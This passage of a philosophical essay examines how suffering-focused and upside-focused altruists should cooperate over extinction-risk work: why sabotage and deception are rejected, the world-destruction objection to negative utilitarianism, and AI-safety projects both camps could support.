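Views based on duties or rights distinguish more sharply between acting and declining to act. DiGiovanni accepts that most of them would strongly condemn deliberately raising extinction risk, but he thinks they would no more condemn someone for not working to reduce it than for not giving as much money as possible to the best charity. Ord has argued that letting humanity end would break a partnership between generations by destroying what our ancestors handed down. DiGiovanni answers that a duty to uphold this partnership might be too demanding, and that we may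 owe more to the victims of our ancestors' atrocities. Even if Ord is right, a general duty to preserve humanity would not require everyone to make a career of it.

### Worse survivors and better options

Deliberate disruption might also fail to reduce suffering. Gloor estimates that at least 80% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay space settlement, so most attempts to prevent settlement by causing one would fail. DiGiovanni fears that survivors might have crueller values and that their power struggles could continue without slowing technology much. He also notes that catastrophes might make highly advanced technology slightly less likely, which a suffering-focused person could consider a benefit. This argument is therefore less decisive than the argument that disruption would damage the cause, and it doesn't count against peaceful criticism.

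Suffering-focused people may also have better options than opposing work to prevent extinction. Suppose there is a 60% chance that preventing a catastrophe adds 10 units of suffering and a 40% chance that it removes 10. Blocking the work would prevent 2 units on average, but with a 40% chance of making things worse. A project that removed 3 units either way would do more good without antagonising anyone. DiGiovanni recommends this kind of work because we know so little about what would happen after extinction.

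Such projects have to exist, however, and some people concerned with suffering doubt that anyone can reliably improve the distant future. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a guide from the Center for Reducing Suffering, Ajantaival (2025) takes this doubt seriously and warns against acting too soon. He cites Vinding's reply that people in games, business and politics often find good strategies without being able to predict outcomes, and DiGiovanni's suggestion to focus on near-term events that could lock in conditions for later suffering. Neither reply shows that any particular project works, but the same ignorance would also make the effects of obstruction hard to predict.

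### Persuasion is not sabotage

People can accept these arguments and still say that preventing extinction may do harm. A participant in *Discussion Thread*, a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that, unlike lying or killing, trying to persuade people not to do work one considers harmful breaks no ordinary norm.

Tomasik largely agrees. He thinks people who like open debate benefit when facts, logic or a clear thought experiment change their minds, even if the person arguing wants to win. He does not think this of deceptive images or smears, which people would reject if they understood what was happening. When two groups disagree about whether an action is right, he often prefers discussing it to acting, because a good argument may benefit both sides.

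Public argument still carries some of the risk to the movement's reputation. An essay against funding extinction-risk work could attract readers who ignore its warnings about violence, or opponents who quote only its bleakest sentences. This is a good reason to state those warnings clearly, but not to hide the argument. If suffering-focused people concealed their doubts, donors could not take those doubts into account, and the two camps could not bargain honestly.

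### When the larger camp gives nothing back

Cooperation can also become one-sided. Far more people want humanity to survive than give priority to preventing suffering, so the larger group may accept the smaller one's restraint and offer nothing in return. Tomasik says that people should stop helping those who don't cooperate. He cites President Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with Republicans in Congress as a warning, because he thinks Obama repeatedly made real concessions and got nothing for them. He adds that if niceness keeps failing, "one has to go on the offensive instead". He was writing about politics, not violence, but the remark shows that reciprocity alone protects the larger group only as long as it cooperates too.

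A camp that rules out sabotage on principle also gives up a threat it might have used in bargaining. It can still withdraw its help, criticize the larger camp in public and work on its own projects. The larger camp has reasons to make concessions anyway. Its members may be unsure of their values, and would also be horrified by a future full of torture. Some concessions require little sacrifice from them, such as fail-safe designs that would prevent disasters they also fear. Gloor argues that people who support work that may harm downside-focused values should partly make up for it with targeted efforts to reduce suffering risks.

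Tomasik thinks that people who want to settle space should put more effort into making settlement humane and well governed than into making it more likely, in return for suffering-focused people accepting it.

Gloor points out that sabotage would be a bad policy even among people with the same values. He imagines two people who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but disagree about how good the future will be. If each tried to wreck the other's work whenever they disagreed, neither would achieve much.

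### The world-destruction objection

Critics may suspect that this restraint is merely tactical because of an old objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that our only moral aim should be to minimize suffering. The theory seems to approve of painlessly killing everyone, since that would prevent all future human suffering. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own similar view in 1955, and R. N. Smart made it in English in 1958.

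Knutsson (2017) replied in a draft that he later published as *The world destruction argument* (2019). He argues that traditional utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness, has an equally disturbing implication because it would justify killing everyone and replacing them with beings whose total welfare was slightly higher.

Suppose that the people alive now and their descendants would have 1,500 units of happiness and 500 of suffering. If everyone were killed and replaced, the replacements would have 3,000 units of happiness and 1,500 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 1,000 to 1,500, so the killing would be right under traditional utilitarianism. Under negative utilitarianism, it would be wrong because suffering would triple, but killing everyone and replacing nobody would be right.

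Knutsson concludes that the objection is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. He even finds killing to create happier beings more objectionable than killing to prevent something worse. But both implications are repugnant, and people who don't want to be killed for either reason may conclude that both theories are wrong.

He describes three replies to smaller cases, such as the doctor who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Utilitarians have accepted that the killing would be right, argued that it would almost never have the best results in real life, or argued that people do more good by following firm moral rules than by calculating the results of every act.

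The second reply makes restraint strategic, since it would lapse if killing everyone ever did have the best results. The third comes closer to a principle, because a person who has really adopted a rule doesn't look for exceptions. Adopting a rule also has a practical benefit, because a person who keeps promises out of duty is easier to trust and trade with. Most consequentialists, as Ord notes, would think it wrong to keep an unenforceable promise if breaking it would do more good without harming their reputation. In an online discussion of negative utilitarianism, one commenter suggested that people with extreme views could also reassure others by visibly refusing to seek unaccountable power.

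In other suffering-focused views, restraint is part of the theory itself. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Its abstract, as quoted in the forum post *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry*, lists two needs that we should normally avoid frustrating: the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy diminished. If meeting some people's needs would frustrate other people's, the theory calls for a fuller ethical analysis instead of just adding up the suffering. Killing people against their will would frustrate their need for autonomy.

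Gloor's combination of altruism and respect for others' goals also gives a principled reason for restraint, as does any view on which people have rights. Knutsson's question is therefore hardest for someone who believes that only the amount of suffering matters. That person can have very good reasons not to harm anyone, but those reasons all depend on the harm's consequences.

### Work that both camps can support

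The Center for Reducing Suffering tries to make the conflict less important by finding work that people with different values can support. Ajantaival extends Althaus and Gloor's comparison of extinction-risk reduction to buying lottery tickets. He argues that replacing the worst tickets with better ones improves the lottery on almost any view, whether or not people want more tickets. He calls such work "non-extinctionist" because it reduces suffering without trying to end humanity.

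DiGiovanni, Gloor and Ajantaival recommend several kinds of work that fit this description.

| Work | Why upside-focused people might want it | Why suffering-focused people might want it | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding against the worst AI failures | It protects the chance of a good future | It makes near misses and reversed goals less harmful | Some safeguards make an AI less useful |
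| Preventing conflict between AI systems | War wastes resources and could destroy everyone | Threats and war could cause suffering on purpose | AI systems may bargain harder if they expect conflict to cost less |
| AI policy that discourages races | Developers have more time to avoid extinction | Developers have more time to check for terrible outcomes | Competing companies and countries must cooperate |
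| Keeping cruel people and AI characters from power | They could ruin a good future | They might want others to suffer | Cruelty can be hard to detect |
| Wider concern for animals and digital minds | More beings could flourish | Fewer victims would go unnoticed | A flawed AI might create more of the beings people care about |

These projects include research on AI personas and safe Pareto improvements. The two camps may not value them equally. Once researchers have dealt with the most obvious dangers, an upside-focused person may want to move on, while a suffering-focused person may still want to reduce a very small risk of disaster further. The camps would then need to bargain about how much to spend.

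Ajantaival also recommends reducing conditions that make many disasters more likely, such as fanaticism, escalating conflict and indifference to some kinds of victims. He compares them to a poor diet, which increases the risk of several diseases, so doctors can recommend a better one without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. He expects the worst outcomes where several of these conditions occur together, so it may be better to keep them all fairly low than to focus only on eliminating one. Evidence about what works is much weaker here than in medicine, because nobody has observed an astronomical disaster.

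### The Forum's debate on survival and quality

In *Discussion Thread*, participants debated whether the next donor or talented worker would do more good by making extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which we survive. The choice has a simple mathematical form. If *p* is the probability of survival and *v* is the value of the future if we survive, then

expected value = *p* × *v*

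Suppose that *p* is 90%, and that *v* is 10 for upside-focused people and −2 for suffering-focused ones. Raising *p* by one percentage point is worth 0.1 to the first group and −0.02 to the second. Improving the surviving future by 1 unit on both scales, perhaps by preventing a terrible form of AI conflict, is worth 0.9 to each. Both groups therefore favour that improvement, even though they disagree about the value of survival.

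Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point may be much easier than raising the quality of the future by one unit. Several participants favoured extinction-risk work because they doubted that anyone could reliably make the distant future better. One added that preventing extinction is good on most moral views, whereas many earlier visions of an ideal society would now seem bad. Others replied that nearly everyone already has reason to prevent extinction, while few people think about how to reach a future worth having.

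Suffering-focused participants generally preferred improving the quality of the future. A negative utilitarian wrote that a future full of suffering would be very bad, though extinction itself would not be bad at all. Another participant feared that work to reduce extinction risk could do more harm than good, but was very uncertain and also doubted that people could do much to improve the future.

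The participants also disagreed about what counted as extinction. Like Bostrom, the organizers had defined it as the end of all intelligent life originating from Earth, so a future in which an AI killed everyone might still count as survival. One participant ignored this definition because it seemed so far from the ordinary meaning. An organizer considered counting such a future as survival only if its digital minds were morally valuable, but another participant objected that people would then have to agree on what was valuable before they could define extinction.

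By the original definition, much of the work to prevent an AI takeover is about the quality of the future rather than whether anyone survives. One participant thought this was true of almost all work on existential risk from AI, and that the main danger of literal extinction would come from a future war. If so, upside-focused and suffering-focused people can work together on much of AI safety even if they disagree about whether humanity's survival is good.
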